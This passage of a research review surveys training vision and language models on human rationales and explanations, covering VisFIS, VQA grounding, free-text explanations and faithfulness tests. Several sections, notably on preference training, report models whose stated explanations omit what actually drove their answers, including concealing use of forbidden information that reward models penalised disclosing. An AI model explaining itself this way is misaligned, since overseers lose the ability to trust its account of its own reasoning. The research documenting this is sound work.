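Ying and colleagues replied with VisFIS (visual feature importance supervision), which gets more from the rationales. It adds four losses to the task loss, two of which use altered copies of the picture. Let e mark the relevant objects and u the others. Then f(x_e) is the model's output when it receives only the relevant objects and f(x_u) its output when it receives only the irrelevant ones, with a constant list of numbers in place of each missing object. If m is the model rationale, the four added losses are

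L_suff = CE(f(x_e), correct answer)

L_unc = KL(uniform, f(x_u))

L_align = −cos(m, e)

L_inv = Σ_{j∈u} |m_j|

The sufficiency loss trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant objects alone. CE is the cross-entropy loss for the answer. The uncertainty loss trains the model to spread its confidence evenly over all answers when the relevant objects are missing, and KL measures how far its output is from that even distribution. The alignment loss rewards similarity between the model rationale and the human one, and the invariance loss penalizes any importance the model rationale gives to irrelevant objects. Because the alignment and invariance losses use input gradients, a model can satisfy them while still depending on a shortcut. It can't satisfy the other two by changing its gradients alone, since they act on its answers.

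Ying and colleagues tested UpDn on three datasets. They made the shift in answer frequencies between training and test milder than in VQA-CP by splitting each group 80/20 between the two. They also kept a second test set with the same answer frequencies as the training data. The table gives accuracy on the shifted tests.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
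| Random subsets of objects | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random rationales | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS was the most accurate on all three, and also on the unshifted tests. It did worse with random rationales than with none, so this time the gain depended on the rationales' content. HINT and SCR lost nearly all of their earlier advantage. Including the yes/no and number questions that the VQA-HAT column leaves out did not restore it. The milder shift is a likelier reason, since a model then gains less by abandoning the usual training answers.

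The 10.5-point gap between human and random rationales on CLEVR-XAI exaggerates how much the information in human rationales helped. Random rationales do harm, because the sufficiency loss then trains the model to give the correct answer from an image that may lack the relevant objects. When Ying and colleagues randomized the rationales for that loss alone, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7%. Randomizing them only for the alignment loss gave 39.6%, and only for the uncertainty loss 41.9%. Randomizing them for the invariance loss gave 44.2%, so identifying the irrelevant objects correctly apparently made no difference there. A fairer baseline is training on random subsets of objects, redrawn each time, which reached 39.1%. By that comparison, human rationales added about 4.7 points.

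The CLEVR-XAI rationales were also unusually good. The dataset consists of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and the program that generates them, rather than an annotator, marks what is relevant. On VQA-HAT, where people marked the pictures, VisFIS beat training on random subsets by 1.9 points. The gain was also small for LXMERT, a larger model with more training, whose accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. Random rationales lowered it to 71.8%.

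### When plausible explanations go with correct answers

If training on rationales works by making explanations more like people's, models with more plausible explanations should be more accurate. Across Ying and colleagues' UpDn models for CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. They then measured the plausibility of about 4 million individual predictions as the rank correlation between the model and human rationales, and sorted the explanations into three groups by sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

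For the most faithful explanations, plausibility strongly predicted whether the answer was correct. In the fitted curves, the chance of a correct answer was about 90% when such an explanation agreed fully with the human rationale and about 12.5% when it agreed least. For the least faithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness. The pattern was similar in the other datasets and in LXMERT, though weaker in some cases.

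A faithful explanation shows which objects the model used. The model will usually be right if it used the relevant objects and wrong if it used others, so the explanation's agreement with people should help predict whether the answer is correct. An unfaithful explanation may point to the relevant objects when the model used something else, so its agreement with people doesn't help predict correctness.

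The finding is still a correlation. The CLEVR-XAI test sets contain about 43,000 questions, so each must appear roughly 90 times in the 4 million predictions, answered by different models. Easy questions could produce part of the pattern if models tend to answer them correctly using the obvious objects. Confidence could also contribute, because removing objects can't lower a prediction's confidence much unless it starts high. But confidence alone can't explain why predictions with faithful, implausible explanations were wrong so often. When an explanation is faithful, a highlight that looks odd to people is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

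### More accurate, with less plausible explanations

The effects of the losses on CLEVR-XAI show that average plausibility and accuracy are loosely connected. Plausibility is again a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

| Losses added to the task loss | Shifted-test accuracy | Plausibility | Suff. | Compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 28.8 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 8.6 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
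| Invariance | 38.9 | 28.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 16.3 | −0.07 | 0.26 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 37.2 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.6 | 35.7 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8 | 22.7 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The full method was the most accurate, but its explanations agreed less with the human rationales than those of the model trained without rationales. Training with the alignment loss alone gave the most plausible explanations, but accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

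Part of the reason may be that training and testing used different explanation methods. VisFIS trains on simple gradients, but Ying and colleagues scored the explanations on CLEVR-XAI with a method that keeps one object at a time and measures the effect of replacing all the others. The result for the alignment loss is more impressive because that model was trained with a third method, a variant of integrated gradients, and agreement still rose under the scoring method. Together with the higher accuracy, this is fairly good evidence that the alignment loss changed what the model used.

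Ying and colleagues offer another reason why a model with implausible explanations can be accurate. In the models with the lowest average plausibility, 51% of the least plausible explanations were also in the least faithful group, compared with 2% in models with middling average plausibility and 24% in those with high average plausibility. An implausible explanation from a model in the lowest group is therefore often a poor description of a prediction that may be sound.

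In the last two columns, VisFIS improved sufficiency from 0.35 to zero but worsened comprehensiveness from 0.48 to 0.30, so the results don't show that it made explanations more faithful. Training on random subsets of objects, without rationales, had a similar effect (−0.05 and 0.22), as one would expect when a model has been trained on incomplete images. Ying and colleagues conclude that supervision generally did not make their models easier to explain. The exception was the model trained with both the sufficiency and uncertainty losses, which balanced the two scores better than any other model, at −0.05 for sufficiency and 0.37 for comprehensiveness.

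The VisFIS paper also proposed judging a model's reasoning by how it behaves on altered pictures. Three "right for the right reasons" metrics measure the model's accuracy when it sees only the relevant objects, its confidence when it sees only irrelevant ones, and how often its answer stays the same when irrelevant objects are added. VisFIS improved all three, raising accuracy on the first from 48.8% to 76.7%. But training on random subsets raised it to 73.6%, so a model can do well on this metric without having learned which objects people consider relevant.

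Such metrics would be most useful if they could predict a model's accuracy on data nobody has collected yet, so Ying and colleagues used results from the unshifted test to forecast accuracy on the shifted one. For UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, forecasts from ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with the real results. Adding the three metrics gave 0.852, and adding plausibility and the faithfulness scores gave 0.861. Using the model's average confidence raised the correlation to 0.907. On GQA the three metrics helped slightly (0.859 to 0.875), but they did not help on VQA-HAT or with LXMERT. Ying and colleagues still consider the metrics reasonable goals for a model, but do not recommend them for predicting how well it will generalize.

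### Missing objects and easier routes to the answer

All of these methods assume that the relevant objects are in the model's input. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that this was often false. In their version of GQA, the object detector correctly identified everything needed for only 30% of the training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, a rationale loss that marks the cow's location teaches the model to answer "cow" from the wrong object. Matching by location alone also marks neighbouring objects. It selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, and 2.6 when Reich and Schultz also required the right name and attributes.

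They corrected only the training input, adding missing relevant objects and fixing misidentified ones, then retrained UpDn with each method. The table shows accuracy on the shifted test questions for which the detector had found all the relevant objects.

| Method | Original input, matched by location | Corrected input, matched by location | Corrected input, matched by identity |
|---|---|---|---|
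| No rationale loss | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Supervised attention | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

Only VisFIS improved noticeably on UpDn with the original input, but every method did with the corrected input, including supervised attention, which earlier studies had dismissed. Reich and Schultz compared each method with UpDn trained without rationales rather than with random ones, so regularization could account for some of the gains. The last two columns partly control for this, because they differ only in the accuracy of the rationales. More accurate rationales added 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for supervised attention, but less than one point for HINT and SCR.

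The largest single improvement came from correcting the input, which required no rationale loss. It raised UpDn's accuracy by 6.6 points, about as much as VisFIS then added. The benefits did not carry over to VQA-HAT, where the methods had inconsistent effects on accuracy. Reich and Schultz point to that dataset's sparser object annotations and its common-sense questions, where the relevant objects are less clear.

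The same study measured whether models used the relevant objects with FPVG, a test from *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023). A prediction passes if the answer stays the same when the model receives only the relevant objects and changes when it receives only the irrelevant ones. The test needs both conditions because a model that ignores the picture always keeps its answer and would pass the first. On VQA-HAT, VisFIS and supervised attention clearly raised the share of predictions that passed, but they did not consistently raise accuracy. As with other removal tests, a model may also fail because it reacts oddly to a picture with most of its objects missing.

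Shifted tests are a weak check on whether a model uses the picture properly. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz applied FPVG to an ordinary UpDn model on VQA-CP. The model answered 14% of the test questions correctly while passing FPVG, and another 36% correctly while failing it. Most of its correct answers therefore did not depend on the relevant objects in the way VQA-CP was supposed to require. This helps explain how random rationales could raise the score, and it means higher accuracy on VQA-CP can't show that a rationale loss worked as intended.

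They built a harder test by editing the model's input. For example, if the question is which animal is in the picture and the detector has found a cat, they change the cat's description to a dog's and ask the question again. UpDn answered only 16.3% of these questions correctly. After training on corrected input, again without a rationale loss, it answered 64.4% correctly, and fewer than 3% of all its answers were correct without passing FPVG. The correction uses annotations of which objects are relevant, but only to make sure that the model's input includes those objects. The lack of a reliable description of the right object seems to have been a large part of these models' problem.

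## Language models fine-tuned on explanations people wrote

A highlight can only mark part of the input, and sometimes the reason for an answer isn't in the input. One question in CoS-E asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". No word in the question explains why "have fun" is right, so an annotator wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A language model trained on such sentences learns to write free-text explanations. Its rationale loss applies to the words it writes, not to scores for parts of the input.

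### What the annotators wrote and what the loss rewards

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe how they collected the CoS-E explanations in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They showed crowd workers each question with its correct answer and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", although no model had predicted anything. One worker explained each question, and 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer.

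Camburu and colleagues asked the e-SNLI workers to use at least half of the words they had highlighted and to write sentences that make sense on their own. For neutral and contradictory pairs, one reason was enough for an explanation to count as correct. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, the error rate was 9.6%.

Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT, an early language model, to maximize

Σ_i log P(e_i | e_{i−k}, …, e_{i−1}, C; Θ)

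Here e_i is the *i*th token of the human explanation, *k* is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, C is the question with its choices, and Θ is the model's parameters. The sum rises as the model gives higher probability to the tokens the person wrote, and it has no term for how the model answers the question. A model that picks "have fun" only because "fun" is often a correct answer can score as well as one that uses what it knows about meals with friends.

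Camburu and colleagues trained one network for both tasks with the loss

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

and set α to 0.6. The network's accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. As with the shared encoders for highlights, the explanation loss can change parameters that the label depends on, but it doesn't require the label to depend on the stated reason.

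### Answering first or explaining first

A language model can write its answer before or after the explanation. The chain rule of probability gives a factorization for each order:

P(answer, explanation | input) = P(answer | input) · P(explanation | input, answer)

P(answer, explanation | input) = P(explanation | input) · P(answer | input, explanation)

When a model generates its answer before its explanation, the explanation cannot influence that answer, although training on explanations may have changed the parameters that produced it.

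When the explanation comes first, the answer can depend on it, but it can also depend directly on the input. Suppose a model reads a positive review of a Spielberg film and writes, "The reviewer calls the film enjoyable." Let *z* be 1 if the review names Spielberg and *e* be 1 if the explanation is favourable, and let the log-odds of a positive label be *u*·*z* + *v*·*e*. If every positive review in training has both features, setting (*u*, *v*) to either (4, 0) or (0, 4) gives each of them the same confidence of 0.98 and the same loss. With (4, 0), the model would still answer "positive" if someone changed its explanation to say that the reviewer was bored.

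Even with the weights (0, 4), the model can still take the shortcut. It can use the name "Spielberg" to decide what kind of explanation to write, then base its answer on that explanation, just as an extractor can use the name to choose which words to highlight.

Camburu and colleagues also tried a stricter design, in which one network writes the explanation and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 81.7%. But among the test pairs they checked by hand, the share of correct explanations rose from 34.7% for the joint network to 49.8%, and to 64.3% when the explaining network used attention. They conclude that a correct label from this system is more likely to rest on the right reasons. The designs differed in more than whether the label or the explanation came first, since they chose the joint network's settings for label accuracy and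 the explaining network's for how well it predicted the human-written explanations.

The label in this design depends on the explanation, but the wording of e-SNLI explanations largely reveals the label. A classifier that read only the human explanations was 96.8% accurate. Phrases such as "does not imply" suggest a neutral pair. The first network can therefore predict a label using a shortcut and encode it in the phrasing of its explanation, much as an extractor can encode a label in the words it selects.

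In another experiment by Camburu and colleagues, a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right but only about seven explanations. They take this as a sign that shortcuts are much less useful for explanations than for labels. But a network that sees both sentences could still get the label from a shortcut in the second sentence and use the full pair to write a correct explanation.

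### Testing whether labels and explanations are associated

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) compared the two designs using T5, a language model that turns one text into another. The joint model answers and then explains. In the pipeline, one model explains without having been trained on answers, and a second answers from the explanation. The table shows how often a model answered correctly when given explanations from different sources. Questions have three answer choices in the first version of CoS-E and five in the second.

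| Text given to the answering model | e-SNLI | CoS-E, 3 choices | CoS-E, 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 97.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 |
| Joint model's explanation | 90.5 | 62.0 | 53.2 |
| Pipeline's explanation | 89.1 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Human explanation and original input | 98.7 | 90.4 | 80.8 |

Hiding the question lowers accuracy by up to 12 points even when the model gets human explanations, because many CoS-E explanations supplement the question rather than replace it. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore consider pipelines a poor fit for such tasks, and instead ask whether answers and explanations are connected inside the joint model.

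In one test, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input. On the three-choice questions, moderate noise had little effect on answers or explanations, and both broke down at about the same noise level. In the hamburger example, the model's explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". In the other test, they used gradients to find the input words that mattered most for the answer, masked them, retrained the model and measured how much worse its explanations became. They also did the reverse, masking the words that mattered most for the explanation and measuring accuracy. In both cases, masking the important words did more damage than masking random words, and the results were similar on all three datasets.

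Wiegreffe and colleagues call this association necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The noise test is especially easy to pass, since enough noise makes the input unreadable and would ruin both outputs even if the model produced them separately. The joint model also writes its explanation after its answer, so it could take the answer from a shortcut and then justify whatever answer it had given. The two would be closely associated, but the explanation would still be false. Failing the tests would have been more informative, because an explanation that stays the same when the answer changes can't be a good account of both answers.

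### Words that change the answer but not the explanation

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted a few words into an input to change the model's prediction, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of them. In one e-SNLI example, changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" changed the model's label from neutral to contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

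They trained T5 models in four ways, with either one model producing both outputs or a separate model for each, and with explanations that either took the label into account or did not. The table gives the percentage of all test inputs for which the search found such an omission.

| Dataset | One model, label not used | Separate models, label not used | One model, label used | Separate models, label used |
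|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 34.6 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 37.0 |
| CoS-E | 51.1 | 59.0 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| ComVE | 48.2 | 48.7 | 42.9 | 51.9 |

The task in ComVE is to identify which of two sentences goes against common sense. A single model that took the label into account had the fewest omissions on all three datasets. But it did worst on ComVE in a second test, which checked whether the reasons in an explanation led the model to the same prediction. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the designs across both tests. The figures in the table are not estimates of how many explanations are unfaithful overall, because a better search would find more omissions and the test ignores other kinds of error. An inserted word might also change the prediction by drawing the model's attention to something else in the sentence. Still, when an insertion changed the label, the explanation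 did not mention the inserted word about half the time on e-SNLI and about 80% of the time on the other two datasets.

The human explanations may have taught the models to leave out reasons. Under Camburu and colleagues' instructions, workers needed to give only one good reason for a neutral pair, so a model that imitates them learns to stop after one, even if its own prediction depended on others.

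More recent systems do better on this test when they use more than human-written text. In Sun's experiments on e-SNLI and ComVE, models that also used highlight explanations had significantly fewer omissions than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, over five random seeds. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports lower rates without fine-tuning, by having a model criticize and revise its explanations. On e-SNLI, the paper found omissions for 18.2% of inputs with this method, compared with 33.3% for Sun's. The underlying models differ, so the gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

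The omission is easier to see in a system for recognising emotions whose predictions depend on a known list of facial muscle movements. In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator to name the active movements. When they set one movement's internal value to zero, the generator dropped it from the explanation only 6% of the time. They then made it hard for the generator to name any movement with a low internal value, and the figure rose to 62%. Training the generator to name the right movements had not been enough to make it use the values behind the emotion prediction.

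### Does learning to explain remove shortcuts?

Free-text explanations might improve a model's reasoning even if they describe it badly. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this with more than 700 trained models in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They fine-tuned six pretrained models to answer and then explain, and compared each with the same model trained only to answer. (Alexis Ross is not the Ross who introduced the gradient penalty.)

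For e-SNLI, they identified words associated with a label in the training data, such as "sleeping" and "nobody" with contradiction. Their hard test set consists of 333 sentence pairs in which such words appear with a different label, so a model that follows the association will be wrong. The table shows the gain in accuracy on those pairs from training on explanations, in percentage points averaged over five random seeds.

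| Model | Parameters (millions) | 1,000 training examples | 50,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 140 | +1.4 | −2.3 |
| T5-base | 220 | little change | −2.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | +3.6 | −1.4 |
| BART-large | 400 | +2.0 | little change |
| T5-large | 770 | little change | little change |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | +3.6 | −2.0 |

Explanations tended to help when training data were scarce and to hurt when data were plentiful. Within a model family, larger models usually benefited more or lost less. Results differed on other tests. On HANS, which was designed to detect models that rely on shared words, GPT-2 large gained two to three points at every training size, while T5-base lost two to five points at every size up to 50,000. On commonsense questions, the effects were mixed and mostly small compared with the variation between seeds.

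The content of the explanations mattered, unlike in the first experiments with HINT and SCR. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations across sentence pairs, BART-large lost 2.5 points on the hard set with 1,000 examples, where the real explanations had added 2.0. HANS was the only test set on which shuffled explanations did no worse than real ones. For commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, but explanations of why the other choices were wrong lowered it by 4.1, even though readers can find them just as plausible.

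Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, found much larger benefits with the opposite order, in which the model explains before it answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 1,000 examples per task and planted a cue that perfectly matched the label. For example, all sentence pairs were long for one label and short for the other. The test data had no such pattern. On e-SNLI, the cues lowered accuracy by an average of 20.3 points when the model only answered, but by 4.9 points when it explained first. On a fact-checking task, the drops were 15.1 and 6.0 points.

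This result conflicts with the smaller models' results less than it seems to. Ross and colleagues also saw most of their gains with about 1,000 examples, and their larger models tended to benefit more. Explaining before answering may also have helped, since the model then has a relevant sentence in its context when it answers.

The length cue still lowered GPT-3's accuracy on e-SNLI by 13.0 points after the model had learned to explain its answers. People don't give sentence length as a reason for a label, so a model that imitates them is unlikely to mention it, even when length has influenced the answer. Ludan and colleagues don't claim that the explanations are faithful. They also got good results with model-written explanations, so the benefit doesn't require a person to write each one.

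### What preference training adds

Developers usually train a chat model further after it has learned to imitate text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. Raters can judge whether an explanation in a response sounds right, and the reward model can learn to predict that judgment, but neither has access to the computation behind the answer.

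In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argue that pretraining and RLHF both favour plausibility. Language models pretrained on trillions of tokens of human text produce human-like explanations by default. RLHF then rewards responses that seem coherent to a human evaluator. They consider this effectively the same as optimizing for plausibility. They add that most evaluations of these explanations also focus on plausibility, and that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness.

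The first part of the argument follows from the training objectives. Agarwal and colleagues present the further claim, that RLHF could work against faithfulness, as a hypothesis ("We posit"). Their examples from GPT-3.5 show that unfaithful explanations exist. In one, swapping the order of two answer options changed the model's verdict on a sentence about football, and the model generated a new justification to match. But they did not compare a model before and after preference training.

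Training with a reward that doesn't measure faithfulness doesn't necessarily make explanations less faithful. If a model solves an equation by the usual steps, the true explanation may also be the one that raters like best. Faithfulness and high ratings conflict when raters would prefer a false explanation to an honest one, for instance because the model used information it had been told to ignore. Agarwal and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, fine-tuning on curated examples of correct reasoning. This has the same weakness as e-SNLI, because the reasoning in the examples may be correct but different from the reasoning the model uses.

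### Preference training measured before and after

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created two such conflicts. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B was told to solve a maths problem without using the solution given in the prompt. In the second, the model had to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun, without relying on stereotypes about the profession mentioned.

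For each training problem, they sampled ten responses and let a reward model pick the best, *c*, and the worst, *r*. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)) − log(π(r|x) / π₀(r|x))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, *x* is the prompt and β controls how strongly the model is held to its starting point. The loss depends only on how probable each text is. Two responses with the same wording have the same effect on it, even if the model copied the solution in one case and worked it out in the other.

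The reward models gave high scores to correct maths answers, but lower ones if the response mentioned using the forbidden solution. When no instruction forbade the solution, correct answers scored well whether or not they mentioned using it. The reward models therefore penalised disclosing a violation, and a model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the solution.

Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer that the forbidden information suggested, didn't mention that information, and answered differently when it was removed. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, first for a single response and then for the majority answer among 16 responses.

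| Training | Maths: single | Maths: majority | Pronouns: single | Pronouns: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller, with added note | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger, with added note | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary preference training raised the rate in six of eight comparisons but lowered it on pronouns with the smaller reward model, so the effect depends on which responses a particular reward model scores highly. The maths result is more reliable than the pronoun result. Ferreira and colleagues used another language model to detect admissions, and it agreed with their own labels on 95% of maths responses but only 79% of pronoun responses.

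As a remedy, the researchers attached an "added note" to the model's response if its answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. The note said that the model had used that information, and the reward model scored the response and note together. In the versions shown here, they added the note only when the original answer was also the one the information suggested. The rate fell in every comparison with the corresponding ordinary reward model, though on majority answers in maths it stayed above the untrained model's. Adding the note to every response did little in a separate test, so the benefit came from marking the answers that had depended on the information.

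The tests were deliberately difficult and used 254 maths problems and 315 pronoun sentences. The reward models scored whole responses, not just explanations. The experiment confirms that preference training can make explanations less faithful in the way Agarwal and colleagues feared, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Other changes in both directions

The effect of training on human explanations is harder to test by comparing faithfulness scores before and after fine-tuning. A small T5 model doesn't explain its answers before fine-tuning, so it has no earlier score. Chat models have one, but fine-tuning can change it even without human explanations. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that training on everyday and medical questions generally made Llama 3 8B's step-by-step reasoning less faithful, while GPT-4's hardly changed.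 An experiment on human explanations therefore needs a comparison model fine-tuned on the same questions without the explanations.

Selecting more faithful training examples doesn't reliably make a model's reasoning more faithful either. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), some ways of choosing examples made GPT-3.5's reasoning more faithful, but they left Llama 3 8B below a simpler baseline. On a test of common misconceptions, fine-tuning raised faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about 20%.

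Current models' explanations are more informative than Agarwal and colleagues' argument might suggest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other language models predict a model's behavior with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best models.

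Plausibility and faithfulness can also rise together. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and larger models' edits overlapped more with human rationales. But larger models differ in more than their exposure to human explanations, so this doesn't show that imitating people made them more faithful. Training can also target faithfulness directly. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, improved faithfulness by training on explanations built with an attribution method. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, improved it by using a faithfulness score as a reward.

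## Language models trained to explain their own behaviour

Human explanations are a poor target for training a model to explain itself faithfully, but experiments on the model can supply a better one. Researchers change an input, check how the model's answer changes, and train the model to report the result. If the answer depended on a director's name, the model is trained to report that, whereas fine-tuning on human explanations would have taught it to leave the name out.

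### Building a target from the model's own predictions

Doi and colleagues construct their targets in four steps:

1. The model classifies a text. Its label is the one to explain, even if it is wrong.
2. The researchers mask one word at a time and record how far the model's confidence in that label drops.
3. They pick the word with the largest drop.
4. They fine-tune the model to name that word when someone asks which word mattered most.

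The drop is the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale.

The toy classifier has weights of 2.0 for "Spielberg", 0.5 for "enjoyable" and −1.0 for "boring". In "Spielberg has made another enjoyable film", removing "Spielberg" lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.30, while removing "enjoyable" lowers it by 0.04. The classifier wrongly labels "Spielberg has made a boring film" as positive. Removing "Spielberg" from that sentence lowers the probability by 0.46, while removing "boring" raises it by 0.15. The target explanation is therefore "Spielberg" for both sentences, unlike the human rationale.

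Removing "Spielberg" changes the label in the "boring" review but not in the other one. Removing a real target often leaves the label unchanged too. When Doi and colleagues masked the target word in 1,000 tweets, the label changed for 34% of them with their smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Masking the words the models named before training did much worse, changing the label 12% and 13% of the time. The researchers call their targets "pseudo-faithful" for this reason.

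### Naming, redacting and rewriting

Doi and colleagues used Tulu-2 7B and 13B, two chat models built on Llama 2. They trained the models on about 50,000 of these explanations at a time, mixed with 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions to preserve their other abilities. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and sorting news headlines by topic.

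The researchers used three styles of explanation. If the model labels the tweet "I hate waking up early" as negative, it can explain the label by naming the word "hate", repeating the tweet with "hate" blacked out, or writing a counterfactual such as "I love waking up early". To score an explanation, the researchers edited the text accordingly and had the model classify it again. The table shows the percentage of explanations whose edits changed the label, before and after training.

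| Model and style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, naming | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
| 7B, redacting | 10.2 → 27.1 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 23.7 → 32.3 |
| 7B, counterfactual | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| 13B, naming | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| 13B, redacting | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| 13B, counterfactual | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

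The score rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Training on the correct labels instead never raised it by more than four points, so the gains came from the explanations and not from extra practice at the task.

The results for naming are the most reliable. Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the format, and before training the models often broke it in the other two styles. On tweets, the 13B model produced 1,291 usable redactions out of 5,000 before training and 4,719 afterwards, so its redaction scores before and after training are based on largely different tweets. For naming, the numbers were 4,618 and 4,964.

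A second problem, which affects all three styles, is that the score also rises if a model's labels become easier to change, whichever word is masked. Training the 13B model to name words in headlines lowered its accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7%, so its behaviour had clearly changed. On tweets, the same training raised accuracy from 71.2% to 78.8%. Masking random words in the same texts would have shown how much of the gain in score came from choosing better words, but the study did not do this with the trained models.

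To test whether models have learned something more general than which words to list, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposed training a model on one style of explanation and checking whether the others improve. On tweets, models trained only to name words also got better scores for redactions and counterfactuals. The evidence from counterfactuals is fairly good, with 1,069 usable cases for the 13B model, but the same model produced only 175 usable redactions of tweets and one of a headline.

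Transfer to new tasks was weaker. After learning to name words in tweets, the 13B model improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on headlines. Redaction and counterfactuals mostly failed to transfer. The words the trained model named successfully suited each task, such as "hate" and "not" in tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" in headlines, so it had not simply memorised a list of emotional words.

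### Rewarding a mention only if it is true

A one-word answer is easy to check but is a very limited explanation. Cheah trained models to explain themselves in sentences, using reinforcement learning. Each training example has two versions of a question, one with an insertion. The insertion is either a random word, such as an adverb before a verb, or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", where A is wrong. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer, and M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. The reward is

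r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

The model is rewarded for mentioning an insertion that changed its answer and for leaving out one that did not. The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentions them gets an average reward of only 0.5.

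Cheah's measure of faithfulness is the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether an insertion mattered (I) and whether the model mentions it (M). If a model mentions 80 of 100 insertions that mattered and 20 of 100 that did not, the correlation is 0.6. Training used e-SNLI and questions about social situations. The new tasks were ComVE and yes/no questions that take several steps to answer.

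| Insertion | Model | Test questions from the training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

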